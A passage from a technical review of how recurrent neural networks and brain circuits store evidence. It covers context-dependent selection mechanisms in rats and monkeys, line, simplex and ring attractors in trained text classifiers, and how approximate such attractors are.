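For example, the colour cue may push a unit onto the flat part of its curve, where a motion signal barely changes the unit's firing rate. If we describe the network by its firing rates, the cue has changed the input. If we describe it by the total input to each unit, the motion signal arrives as usual but the recurrent connections fail to pass it on, so the cue has changed the recurrence. The lasting effect on the answer is the same under both descriptions. Whether the cue changes input or recurrence therefore depends partly on the description, although firing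 rates are the more natural choice when the recordings are of spikes.

Even in terms of firing rates, training favours selection-vector modulation. To test whether other solutions were possible, Pagan and colleagues replaced only the input weights of trained networks. Each of the three contributions is a dot product between the input weights and a vector that can be computed from the trained network. The researchers could therefore choose input weights that made one contribution large and set both the other two and the lasting effect of irrelevant pulses to zero.

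In this way they built networks at any chosen point in the triangle. All of these networks solved the task and gave similar results under the analysis that Mante and colleagues had used on the monkey recordings. A network's resemblance to the recordings is therefore weak evidence that the brain uses the same mechanism. The 1,000 trained networks show which solutions this training procedure tends to find, and these are only a small part of the possible ones.

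Networks from other studies fall elsewhere in the triangle. Pagan and colleagues place an idealized circuit by Langdon and Engel at the corner for indirect input modulation. A network by Flesch and colleagues lies halfway between selection-vector modulation and direct input modulation.

### What single pulses showed in rats

Because averages over whole trials don't separate the mechanisms, Pagan and colleagues designed a task that let them measure the response to single pieces of evidence. Rats heard 1.3 seconds of short tones, about 40 per second, each high or low in pitch and played from the left or the right. In one context, a rat had to turn toward the side that had played more tones. In the other, it had to turn right if there were more high tones and left if there were more low ones. The tones came at random times that the researchers knew exactly, so they could use regression to estimate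 how a single tone changed the neural activity that followed.

The recordings covered 3,495 neurons in seven rats. In five rats, the electrodes were in the frontal orienting fields, which may correspond to the monkey's frontal eye field, and in the other two they were in a neighbouring frontal area. The choice axes for the two contexts were almost parallel, with an average angle of 1.6 degrees between them, which supports the assumption behind the triangle.

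For each rat and each feature, the researchers then measured the difference between the two contexts in the neural state's position along the choice axis, as a function of the time since a tone. In some cases the difference appeared almost immediately, and in others it grew gradually. In the same rat, it could appear quickly for location and slowly for pitch, and the researchers found no apparent correlation between the two features. All the rats did the task well, so their performance did not reveal this variation.

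The theory also predicts that the mechanism affects behaviour. Suppose a rat commits to a choice at time T based on its position on the choice axis, so that a tone at time t has had T − t to take effect. Under direct input modulation, the cue changes the effect of early and late tones by the same amount, whereas under the two slow mechanisms it changes the effect of tones near the decision less. In the two-unit network, the change is 1 for a pulse that arrives one step before the decision and close to 2 for one that arrives much earlier.

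Pagan and colleagues tested this by fitting a straight line to each neural difference over time and another to the corresponding difference in how strongly the rat weighted tones at each point in the trial. The neural and behavioural slopes had a correlation of −0.73 across 14 cases (two features in each of seven rats). To avoid a spurious match, they used tones from the first half of each trial for the neural slopes and tones from the second half for the behavioural ones.

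This is good evidence that the rats differ in how quickly context takes effect, since noise alone would be unlikely to produce matching differences in neurons and behaviour. However, the sample is small. The correlation was −0.71 for each feature separately, but with seven points each, the researchers report only P < 0.1. One rat contributed 2,047 neurons and another only 54, so some neural estimates rest on far less data than others.

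The measurements show how much of each rat's solution is direct, but they can't separate indirect input modulation from selection-vector modulation, which have the same values in the last three columns of the table above. Separating them requires knowing the selection vector in each context, which Pagan and colleagues could not observe. They also note that recurrent dynamics too fast for the recordings to resolve could look like direct input modulation, although the smooth range of speeds across the rats makes this less likely for most of them.

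### Changed recurrence or changed input

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, returned to the original monkey recordings with a different method. Instead of training a network on the task and comparing it with the brain, they fitted linear systems directly to the neural activity:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

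Here x is a low-dimensional state, from which another matrix reconstructs the activity of the recorded neurons. The matrix A describes the recurrent dynamics, and B describes how the motion and colour signals u enter them. The researchers also inferred u from the recordings.

The study compared four versions of the model. The cue could change only the recurrence (A) in the first, only the input (B) in the second, both in the third, and neither in the fourth, where only the starting state could differ. The test was how well each version predicted kinds of trial left out of the fit. Changing A and changing B worked about equally well. Allowing both to change brought no improvement, and allowing neither to change gave substantially worse predictions. The recordings therefore show that the cue changes the recurrence or the input, but this comparison can't show which.

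The fits captured only 27% of the variance in the unsmoothed activity, but a much more flexible model did hardly better, so the linear form is probably not the main limitation. A larger problem is that most of the neurons came from separate sessions. Averages over such recordings don't contain the shared trial-to-trial fluctuations that might help distinguish the two mechanisms.

It is surprising that the version with changing inputs fits, because the original study had treated changing inputs as unlikely. It fits because the changes it needs are small. For monkey A, irrelevant motion entered 38% more weakly than relevant motion, and irrelevant colour entered 22% more weakly than relevant colour. The direction in which motion entered rotated by about 33 degrees between contexts, and the direction for colour rotated by about 25 degrees.

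Small rotations can be enough because most of an input may lie in directions that have no lasting effect. Suppose we add a third unit to the two-unit network, and its activity fades without affecting the other two. The selection vector is then (1, 1, 0). Suppose also that the push is (1, 1, 5) when the feature is relevant and (1, −1, 5) when it is irrelevant. The two pushes have the same length and are only about 22 degrees apart, but the first has a lasting effect of 2 and the second has none. A plot of the two inputs would show a strong signal in nearly the same direction in both contexts.

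Recordings from sensory areas offer some support for the view that the cue changes recurrent processing. If the cue altered the motion signal at its source, neurons in the visual area that processes motion should respond differently when motion is irrelevant. Mante and colleagues found no consistent change in firing rates there in monkey A, though they did not publish the data. They also cite two studies with similar tasks that found no such change.

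This is evidence against a strong early filter, but weaker evidence against input modulation in general, because the cue could act on the pathway between the sensory area and the prefrontal cortex, or change the pattern of activity without much effect on average firing rates. Pagan and colleagues also cite several studies that support early filtering in other tasks and species, and suggest that its use may vary between tasks and individuals.

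The two fitted models respond differently to a brief push in a random direction. With changing recurrence, the disturbance grows for a while before it fades, whereas with changing inputs it fades from the start. The model with changing inputs also holds relevant evidence less well, but compensates with stronger, longer-lasting inputs. Briefly stimulating the cortex and watching how the activity decays might therefore distinguish the models, although the stimulation would have to be weak enough for a linear description to remain valid.

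Both models also differ from a single line attractor. Their slowest mode lasts longer than a trial, as a line attractor requires, but about a third to a half of their modes have time constants above 224 milliseconds. The relevant evidence first enters mainly through modes that fade within 140 to 224 milliseconds, and the choice signal appears in the slowest modes only later in the trial. When Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to a trained network, they found fewer slow modes and no sign of these two phases. The trained network may therefore capture the principle of selection but still be too simple as a model of the monkey's cortex.

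### Looking for the intermediate step

Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, asked what connections a network needs for each mechanism to be possible. They began with networks whose recurrent weight matrix W has rank 1, so W = mnᵀ/N, where m and n are lists of numbers and N is the number of units. All feedback in such a network passes through a single number, the dot product of n with the firing rates.

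These networks can solve the task, but only by input modulation. In terms of firing rates, the recurrent part of the Jacobian is DW, and multiplying it by n from the left gives

nᵀDW = (nᵀDm/N) nᵀ

The result is a multiple of n, so the selection vector points along n whatever the cue does to D. The cue still changes the input Du, so a rank-1 network can select evidence by changing how that evidence enters. When Zhang and colleagues trained such networks, the selection vector stayed the same across contexts while the direction of the input changed.

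They then designed a network of rank 3 in which motion and colour each pass through an intermediate signal before reaching the running total. Its selection vector has the form

s = n_dv + c n_iv

where n_dv selects what goes directly into the running total, n_iv selects what goes into the intermediate signal, and c is the strength of the connection from the intermediate signal to the running total. A cue that changes c rotates the selection vector. In their example, each feature reaches its intermediate signal equally well in both contexts, but c is large when the feature is relevant and close to zero when it is not. This is pure selection-vector modulation.

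The rank-3 network and the rank-1 networks look alike under the averaging analysis of Mante and colleagues. This confirms Pagan and colleagues' warning in networks whose mechanism is known exactly. The formula suggests looking instead for activity in at least three directions, which selection-vector modulation needs: one for the input, one for the intermediate signal and one for the running total. Zhang and colleagues propose signatures of this mechanism in both single neurons and the whole population.

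Measuring the size of an intermediate signal in the brain would help show whether a cue changes the input or the selection vector. If irrelevant evidence reaches the intermediate signal at full strength but goes no further, the cue is changing the selection vector. If the evidence is already weakened when it arrives, the cue is changing the input. Finding the intermediate signal is not enough to distinguish the two, because a cue could also act on the connection from the input to that signal, which by definition counts as input modulation.

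Such a measurement requires recording many neurons simultaneously while single pulses of evidence arrive. The rat experiments used pulses, but the researchers combined neurons recorded in different sessions. Pagan and colleagues expect that large simultaneous recordings and newer methods for inferring a population's dynamics will let researchers estimate the selection vector in each context. The monkey fits are a reason for caution, because a model can describe the activity well without showing which of its parts the cue changes.

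## When the line becomes a triangle, a plane or a cube

The monkeys' task needs one running total per trial, as does deciding whether a review is favourable, but other tasks need several quantities. A network that sorts news articles into three topics has to compare three amounts of evidence. A network that reports the average of the last two pulses has to hold two values, which is why Sussillo and Barak found a plane of slow points in theirs. In general, the attractor manifold has as many dimensions as there are independent quantities to remember.

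Aitken and colleagues ran the main test of this principle. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate networks to sort news articles and encyclopedia entries by topic, to predict reviewers' star ratings, and to tag online comments with emotions. They then searched each network for slow points at zero input, as in the sentiment studies.

### Why three topics need only two dimensions

Aitken and colleagues had expected one dimension per topic, but networks with three topics used two. The explanation lies in the last step, where a function called the softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ into probabilities:

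p₁ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

Suppose an article contains five pieces of evidence for sport and two each for business and world affairs, so the scores are (5, 2, 2). The softmax gives sport a probability of about 91%. The result is the same for (8, 5, 5), because adding 3 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number. Storing the two cases in different places therefore wouldn't improve the network's predictions.

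Subtracting the average from each set of scores turns both into (2, −1, −1). The three numbers then always add up to zero, so any two determine the third. With N exclusive classes, N − 1 independent numbers remain.

The subtraction also explains the shape. It turns one piece of evidence for the first class, (1, 0, 0), into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The directions for the three classes are then 120 degrees apart. For N classes, the cosine of the angle between any two directions is −1/(N − 1), which gives 180 degrees for two classes and about 109.5 for four. A text has a limited number of words, so the state can only go so far in each direction. It goes furthest when every word favours the same class. These cases form the corners, and all other texts lie between them. The result is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four, which are all examples of a simplex.

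This argument shows that the total amount of evidence is useless to the network, but the softmax doesn't prevent the network from storing it.

### Triangles and tetrahedra in trained networks

Aitken and colleagues first used an artificial language with one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. The correct label is the class with the most evidence words. With three classes, the top two principal components captured more than 97% of the variance in the network's states, which filled an equilateral triangle. Each class's readout vector pointed to one corner. Each evidence word moved the state toward its class's corner by about the same amount wherever the state was, and the neutral word hardly moved it. With N classes, for N up to ten, N − 1 dimensions captured more than 95% of the variance.

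Networks trained on real text had less regular versions of the same shapes. AG News is a collection of short news descriptions on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Training on three of these topics produced a triangle, in which a word like "football" pushes the state toward the sports corner. With all four topics, the LSTM and the GRU had a tetrahedron. Aitken and colleagues also found triangles and tetrahedra in networks trained on three or four categories from DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts.

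The eigenvalues match the shapes. In the LSTMs, two modes outlasted an average text with three classes, and three modes did with four. These modes moved the state within the manifold, while the others decayed within a few tokens. Modes can outlast a text more easily here than in the Yelp networks, because an AG News description averages only 35 words. Even a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.99 keeps 70% of its content over that length.

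Counting the slow modes is stronger evidence than measuring the variance. Aitken and colleagues tried several measures of dimension on the artificial language and adopted the two that best matched the predicted N − 1, so the match on those measures is partly a product of the choice. One is the number of principal components needed for 95% of the variance. The other is the participation ratio. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it is

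(Σμ)² / Σμ²

This equals 2 when two components have equal variance and the rest have none, and falls toward 1 as one component dominates. The time constants don't depend on either measure.

### Star ratings

Networks trained to predict one to five stars from Yelp reviews had a plane of slow points with two slow modes, and two dimensions held more than 98% of the variance. The plane may be surprising because star ratings have an order, so a network could keep a single sentiment score along a line divided into five sections. Networks trained on Amazon reviews also had a plane, as did those trained on only one-, three- and five-star reviews.

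Aitken and colleagues describe the two dimensions as roughly sentiment and intensity, which fits how single words move the state. "Horrible" moves it in a different direction from "poor", so repeating "poor" never has the same effect as one "horrible". "Okay" counts as evidence for three stars, whereas a network with only a sentiment score would have to ignore it.

To test this reading, they gave each word in another artificial language two scores, one for sentiment and one for intensity. "Awesome" scores (2, 1) and "good" scores (1, −½). Two "good"s add up to (2, −1), which has the same sentiment as one "awesome" but lower intensity, and the labelling rule gives two "good"s four stars and one "awesome" five. Networks trained on this language had a plane much like the one in the Yelp networks. The researchers designed the language after seeing the Yelp networks, so this result shows that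 two such scores are enough to produce the plane, but the Yelp networks may divide the information differently.

A simpler version of the language is harder to reconcile with the principle. It has only "good", "bad" and a neutral word, and the label depends on the count of "good" minus the count of "bad", so the task requires remembering only one number. With three labels, the slow points formed a bent line that widened into a small two-dimensional region. With five labels, they spread over much more of a plane.

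The readout is a likely reason for the bend. In their experiments with artificial languages, Aitken and colleagues left out the constant that a readout normally adds to each score. Without it, every label's score on a straight line through the origin is proportional to the state's position, so labels between the two extremes can never have the highest score. Bending the line around the origin solves this because each readout vector can then point to a different section of the curve. The shape of the manifold can therefore depend on how the network reads out its answer as well as on what it has to remember.

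### Labels that don't exclude each other

A comment can express both admiration and approval, so a network that tags emotions makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label. If a label applies once its evidence exceeds 4, scores of (5, 2, 2) select only the first label, but adding 3 to each score gives (8, 5, 5), which selects all three. The network can no longer discard the average, so N labels need N dimensions.

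If each yes-or-no label adds one dimension, two labels should produce a square instead of a line. Aitken and colleagues trained networks on two emotions from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments, and found a two-dimensional manifold with two slow modes. With three labels in an artificial language, they found a cube. The network used three dimensions, one for each label, and words that bear on different labels pushed its state in perpendicular directions. Treating the eight possible combinations of labels as exclusive classes would have required seven dimensions.

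Networks trained on real comments matched the prediction only when the data were balanced. For the two-label test, the researchers resampled the comments so that all four combinations of labels were equally common. When they trained a network on three emotions, its slow points formed roughly a plane, with two slow modes instead of the three that the principle predicts. The researchers suspect the cause is that few comments had more than one label. If two labels almost never occur together, the network can treat them as alternatives with little loss of accuracy.

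### Predicting the dimension from word counts

Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions without a trained network, by applying latent semantic analysis, a technique from information retrieval, to the training texts. For each word, they counted how often it appears in examples of each class, which gives N numbers per word. A singular value decomposition then finds the patterns across classes that best reproduce all the words' counts when mixed in different proportions. The predicted number of dimensions is the number of patterns needed to capture nearly all the variance in the counts.

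An invented example shows how five star ratings can lead to two dimensions. The numbers are a word's frequency in reviews with each rating, relative to its average over all ratings:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment pattern | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Intensity pattern | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| "horrible": intensity − 2 × sentiment | 6 | 1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
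| "poor": −sentiment − ½ × intensity | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −3 |

"Horrible" is most common in one-star reviews and "poor" in two-star reviews. Each word's row has five numbers, one per star rating, but both rows are mixtures of the same two patterns, so a network can track the evidence from both words with two running totals. In the real Yelp counts, two patterns explained more than 95% of the variance, which matches the two dimensions of the networks.

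The prediction is a weaker test for exclusive topics. Once we subtract a word's average over the N classes, its numbers add up to zero, so N − 1 patterns are always enough. Word counts can therefore never predict more than N − 1 dimensions this way. They are most informative when they predict fewer, as they do for the star ratings, where N − 1 would be four.

### How the training penalty changes the shape

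The same data can produce different shapes depending on how strongly the network is regularized. Aitken and colleagues trained their networks with L2 regularization, which favours small weights by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. As they increased the penalty on the networks that predict star ratings, accuracy mostly fell gradually, with a few sharp drops. The plane collapsed to a line at the first sharp drop, and the line collapsed to a point at the second.

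A network whose attractor has collapsed to a line keeps a single sentiment score and assigns each of the five ratings its own section of the line, as one might have expected. After the second collapse, the network has no mode that lasts as long as a review, yet it still does better than chance. Aitken and colleagues say it is unclear how. The state would still contain traces of the last few words, which may be enough.

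With four news topics, a stronger penalty flattens the tetrahedron into a square. Four topics can be arranged around a square in three ways, depending on which topics are opposite each other. Aitken and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture and counted the arrangements. If the arrangement were random, each of the three would occur about ten times.

| Opposite corners | Networks out of 30 |
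|---|---|
| Sports and business; world and science | 26 |
| Sports and science; world and business | 4 |
| Sports and world; business and science | 0 |

The word counts explain this preference. Words that favour sports usually count against business (a correlation of −0.81) and against science and technology (−0.61). In the most common arrangement, one coordinate of the square stores sports minus business, and the other stores world minus science. An article with three pieces of evidence for sports, three for business, two for world and none for science has coordinates (0, 2), and the network wrongly classifies it as world. Articles with strong evidence for both sports and business are rare, so having these two topics share a coordinate causes few errors.

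The update-gate network seems to learn a square for the four news topics in every case, unlike the GRU and the LSTM, so the architecture also affects the shape.

With a weaker penalty, star-rating networks used more than two dimensions and were more accurate than a bag-of-words model. Shuffling the words of a review lowered their accuracy. The extra dimensions may therefore help with word order, as the modifier subspace does in the sentiment GRU, though Aitken and colleagues did not study the mechanism. The ratings remained nearly separable in the top two dimensions. A clean plane is thus typical of a middle range of penalties, and the most accurate networks contain a plane but also use extra dimensions.

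### Intent detection, where the simplex breaks down

Voice assistants use intent detection to work out whether a request is about the weather, music or a restaurant booking. This task also sorts texts into exclusive classes, so the theory predicts a simplex. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) tested this prediction on SNIPS, a set of about 14,500 requests divided almost equally among seven intents.

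Seven classes should give six dimensions, but the networks often used only four or five, depending on their architecture, the number of units and the length of the word vectors. For every word-vector length tested, networks of at least one size solved the task in fewer than six dimensions without losing accuracy. Regularization can't explain the difference, because these networks had none, and Aitken and colleagues found that weaker regularization led to more dimensions.

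The fixed points were also unexpected. Starting from more than 25,000 states, the search found a few separate stable points with saddles between them:

| Network | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

None of these networks has a stable point for each of the seven intents, yet at the end of a request the states form seven well-separated clusters, each aligned with its own readout vector. At least some of the clusters must therefore consist of states that would move elsewhere if the network kept running without input. This doesn't affect the network's answer, which it gives as soon as the request ends.

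The length of the requests probably matters, since the examples in the paper, such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark", have only five to seven words, and the first word often gives the intent away. A network reading such requests hardly needs to preserve evidence or weigh it against later words. It only has to reach the right region by the end of the request, which takes fewer than N − 1 dimensions. Seven clusters could fit around a circle in a plane, with a readout vector pointing to each. A network needs N − 1 dimensions to keep every relative score, but it can keep the labels apart with fewer.

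The networks are also very small, with 10 to 20 units compared with 256 or more in the networks that Aitken and colleagues trained on real text. It would help to train large and small networks on both kinds of data. The number of stable points and saddles doesn't by itself rule out a slow manifold, since such points can lie on one, as they do in the moving-average network. The time constants of the modes between these points would show whether the state drifts slowly enough there to store evidence.

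*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026), a longer follow-up, added ATIS, a set of requests for flight information in which almost three quarters of the examples have the same intent, "flight". For the 16 intents analysed, the theory predicts 15 dimensions, but nine captured 95% of the variance in a 64-unit GRU.

Part of this gap may arise because a direction that matters only for a rare intent adds very little variance, just as the modifier subspace did in the sentiment GRU. But the network's errors show that it also failed to separate many of the rare intents. It classified 93.7% of the requests correctly, but always answering "flight" would have scored 71%. It got none of the six "meal" requests right, having seen only six in training, and their final states were mixed with those of other rare intents.

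Separate clusters were neither necessary nor sufficient for correct answers. Requests about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster, but their readout vector pointed away from the cluster's centre, and the network recognized only two of the eight requests. Requests about aircraft overlapped with another cluster, but their readout vector was well aligned, and the network recognized six of nine. These counts are small, but they illustrate that you can't tell how well a network classifies from a picture of its states alone.

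### Attractors shared between tasks

Each network described so far learned one task, or one task with two cues. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single networks on 15 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments. A constant input specified the task. In the simplest memory task, the network receives a direction as input, holds it through a delay and then responds in the same direction. In the "anti" version, it responds in the opposite direction.

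A direction is one continuous quantity, so the principle predicts a one-dimensional manifold. The researchers found an approximate ring attractor, which also suits an animal's heading. For tasks that require remembering only which half of the circle a direction falls in, the network used two stable points. The stimulus is a direction in both cases, so the shape depends on what the network has to remember about it.

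To find out whether two tasks share an attractor, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the task input from one to the other:

u = (1 − α) u_A + α u_B

Driscoll and colleagues searched for fixed points at 20 values of α between 0 and 1. If an attractor was present at every value and moved smoothly as α changed, they counted it as the same attractor in both tasks. By this test, several tasks that require remembering a direction share one ring, and two tasks that require remembering a category share the same pair of stable points. They call these reusable pieces of dynamics "motifs".

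A network trained on the simple memory task and its "anti" version uses the same ring for both. The task input determines where on the ring a stimulus sends the state, so the same stimulus leads to opposite positions in the two tasks. During the delay, the ring lies in directions that don't affect the output, and it rotates into directions that do when the signal to respond arrives.

Networks still shared attractors between tasks when Driscoll and colleagues made them nearly ten times larger and trained them without noise, which suggests that the sharing isn't due to a lack of capacity for separate attractors. Not all tasks shared them, however. When the researchers compared a delayed "anti" task with one that requires an immediate response toward the stimulus, the relevant fixed point jumped, partway between the two inputs, to a distant position. They note that a different path between the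 inputs might still reveal a shared fixed point.

Silencing parts of the network gave more direct evidence. In networks whose units can't have negative activity, each motif depends largely on its own cluster of units. Silencing the cluster involved in delayed responses impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. In networks whose units can also have negative activity, the motifs still exist but are spread over many units, so sorting units into clusters can't reveal them.

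The ring is the usual solution for remembering a direction, but it isn't required. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training networks with a penalty for similarity to the usual solution. One of these networks, trained to remember an angle, had a line of unstable fixed points with oscillating modes instead of the ring.

### Tasks that adding up cannot solve

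Aitken and colleagues say that integration alone can't solve translation or language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Totals don't preserve word order, however many a network keeps. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so they would leave a pure integrator in the same state, but they need different translations.

Integration alone isn't enough to track brackets of more than one kind. With one kind, a network can count the open brackets by adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one, and a line attractor can store the result. With two kinds, the sequences "([" and "[(" have the same totals, one open bracket of each kind, but the next closing bracket must be "]" in the first and ")" in the second. Adding a second dimension for the second total doesn't solve this, because the network also has to store which bracket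 came last. Aitken and colleagues suggest that integration could still be part of the solution to such tasks, as it is in the sentiment networks that handle "not".

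## How exact the lines are

Most of the points on these lines, triangles and rings are slow points rather than fixed points, and the researchers who found them usually call the shapes approximate. A short argument suggests that training could not have produced exact ones:

1. At every point of an exact line attractor, the recurrent Jacobian has an eigenvalue of exactly 1.
2. Almost any small change to the weights moves this eigenvalue away from 1.
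3. Training sets the weights only approximately.
4. Trained networks therefore have no exact line attractors.

Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem, and it affects Seung's model of the eye as much as a network trained on reviews. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) accepts that exact lines are fragile but argues that this matters much less than it seems.

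### Why small changes destroy an exact line

The derivation for the Yelp LSTM showed that the first premise is a mathematical fact. In the two-unit network from the first section, with weights [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]], every state on the horizontal axis is a fixed point as long as the left column stays at (1, 0), whatever the other two weights are. But even a small increase in the bottom-left weight, from 0 to 0.001, moves the eigenvalue from 1 to about 1.001, and only (0, 0) remains fixed. A random change to all four weights preserves a line of fixed points only if it satisfies an exact equation, which has probability zero.

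A designer could keep the line exact throughout training by fixing the left column at (1, 0) and training only the right one. The sentiment networks have no such constraint. They are also nonlinear, so an exact line would require an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at every point along it.

Ordinary training can't make the line exact, because it changes the weights in finite steps estimated from random samples of the data, and it stops after a limited time. An exact line also wouldn't help with the task, since a network that reads 175-word reviews doesn't need to remember them forever.

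The argument is therefore sound for ordinary trained networks, but its conclusion is about what happens if the network runs forever. It would show that a network can't use a line attractor to classify reviews only if a network without an exact line also lost its total before the review ended, and nothing in the argument supports that.

### What survives a small change

Ságodi and colleagues illustrate the point with a network of two units that inhibit each other, in continuous time:

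dx/dt = −x + [Wx + b]₊, with W = [[0, −1], [−1, 0]] and b = (1, 1)

The brackets with the plus sign replace negative values with zero. The fixed points fill the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The eigenvalue is 0 along the segment, which is equivalent to 1 in discrete time, and −2 across it.

If W changes slightly at random, the segment of fixed points disappears. With probability 3/4, a single stable point remains. With probability 1/4, there are three fixed points, a stable one at each end and a saddle between them. The table gives an example of each, using the researchers' own examples scaled down a hundredfold:

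| Change to W | Fixed points | Eigenvalue along the segment | Eigenvalue across it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The whole segment | 0 | −2 |
| 0.001 × [[−2, 1], [1, −2]] | One, stable, in the middle | −0.003 | −2.001 |
| 0.001 × [[1, −2], [−2, 1]] | Three, with a saddle in the middle | +0.003 | −2.001 |

The three networks behave almost identically for a long time, although their fixed points alone would make them look unrelated. In each, a displacement off the segment fades with a time constant of 0.5. In the two altered networks, displacements along the segment shrink or grow with a time constant of about 333.

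Fenichel's persistent manifold theorem describes what happens to a line attractor when the network's equations change slightly. It applies to a bounded curve or surface of fixed points if displacements off the surface shrink at a rate clearly above zero, a condition called normal hyperbolicity. After a sufficiently small, smooth change to the equations, a slightly shifted surface of the same shape still exists and still attracts nearby states. Its distance from the old surface is at most proportional to the size of the change. A state on the new surface stays on it, except possibly at an edge, such as the end of a line. The fixed points may not survive, so the state may drift along the surface, but its speed is also at most proportional to the size of the change.

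Roughly speaking, a small change shifts every eigenvalue a little. An eigenvalue of −2 stays well below zero, so the attraction survives, but even a slight shift makes an eigenvalue of 0 positive or negative.

Ságodi and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction, since trained networks aren't made by slightly altering an exact line attractor. If a network has a bounded, attracting surface on which the state moves at a speed of at most η, then a change of size η or less to the network's equations makes every point on the surface a fixed point. The proof subtracts the remaining velocity from the function F, but there may be no setting of the weights that produces the changed function. The speed η therefore measures how closely the network behaves like a line attractor, not how close its weights are to those of an exact one.

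They also altered an existing model of the circuit that fruit flies use to track their heading. With six neurons, the model has an exact ring of fixed points. Random changes to its weights left between 2 and 12 fixed points, depending on the direction of the change rather than its size, but the attracting ring remained.

The attraction also has to hold all the way around the ring. Another method builds a ring by prescribing fixed points and eigenvalues at three places on it. In networks built this way, a displacement of only 0.00001 out of the ring's plane typically sent the state away from the ring. The prescribed points were attracting, so an analyst who checked only those would have missed the problem.

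A different response to fragility is to look for forms of memory that don't need a continuum of fixed points. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) considers networks with periodic activity for this purpose.

### How far a slow drift moves the state

A state moving at speed v or less travels a distance of at most vt in time t. Ságodi and colleagues use this to show that the memory error after time t, averaged over the surface, is at most t times the highest speed on the surface.

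For example, let the state's position x on a line from −1 to 1 drift by 0.001 x(1 − x²) per token when no evidence arrives. The drift is zero only at −1, 0 and 1, so the line has three fixed points, and the middle one is unstable. The drift is fastest, at 0.000385 per token, when x is about ±0.58. Over a 175-token Yelp review, the state therefore drifts by at most about 0.07 on a line 2 units long.

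| Starting position | After 175 tokens | After 1,000 tokens | After 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

After 175 tokens the three positions are still easy to tell apart, but after 5,000 tokens the network's state shows only that the score was positive. One could accurately describe this network as a line attractor for short texts and as two stable points with a saddle between them for very long ones.

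Even a slow drift can determine how a nearly balanced review is classified. If an early "great" puts the score at 0.1 and a late "awful" subtracts 0.1, the score ends slightly above zero because the contribution of "great" has grown by then. The bound is therefore more reassuring for clearly positive or negative reviews than for nearly balanced ones.

### Slow rings in trained networks

Ságodi and colleagues tested whether training produces such approximations by giving networks two tasks that require remembering an angle. In one, the network adds up a changing angular velocity over 256 steps. In the other, it receives the position of a target on a circle and has to indicate that position after a delay of 50 to 400 steps. They trained vanilla networks with three different response curves, as well as LSTMs and GRUs, in three sizes from 64 to 256 units (the LSTMs had half as many). They trained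 ten networks of each kind and size and analysed those whose normalized error was below −20 decibels, or 1%.

The researchers ran each network without noise for 16 times the length of a trial, kept the slow parts of its path, and fitted a closed curve through them. To find fixed points, they looked for places where the drift along the curve changes direction. Most solutions had a slow ring on which stable points alternated with saddles, and the number of fixed points varied widely between networks. Less often, the state kept circling on a slow torus. The researchers show eigenvalues for two networks. In both, the largest fluctuates around zero along the ring and the second largest is clearly lower, as the theorem requires.

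Over the 256 steps of training, the networks' memory errors stayed within the bound set by the highest speed on the ring. In the long run, the error depended on the number of fixed points, because each state ends up at a stable one. If N stable points are evenly spaced with saddles halfway between them, the average error eventually reaches 90/N degrees, which is 22.5 degrees for four points and 7.5 for twelve. Two networks can therefore perform equally well over the training steps but very differently over longer periods.

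Some of the researchers' choices made a ring more likely. They added noise to the state during training, which favours networks that return to the ring, and they fitted a closed curve to points near the target circle. As a check, they confirmed that long runs of the network ended at the stable points they had identified on the curve. The comparison excludes networks that failed the task, so it shows how good solutions work but not how often training finds one.

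### What a cutoff on q hides

The sentiment studies reported a cutoff for q rather than the drift along their lines, and a point with a small q can still drift noticeably. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used q = |F(h) − h|² / N with a cutoff of 10⁻⁸. The state moves √(Nq) in one step. If N = 256, for example, the state as a whole moves 16 times as far as a typical unit does. A point at the cutoff then moves by √(256 × 10⁻⁸) = 0.0016 per step, or up to 0.28 over 175 steps if the drift keeps its direction.

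Whether 0.28 matters depends on the length of the line. It is 14% of a line 2 units long, but only 1.4% of a line 20 units long. Readers can therefore learn little about memory from a cutoff for q unless the researchers also report the line's length.

In the drift example above, q never exceeds 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ if the network has 256 units, so every point on the line would pass the cutoff. A search would return an unbroken row of "fixed points", though only three exist. A leaky integrator with an eigenvalue of 0.999 has a single fixed point, but its speed is 0.001 times the distance from that point, so every state on its slow axis within a distance of 1.6 would also pass.

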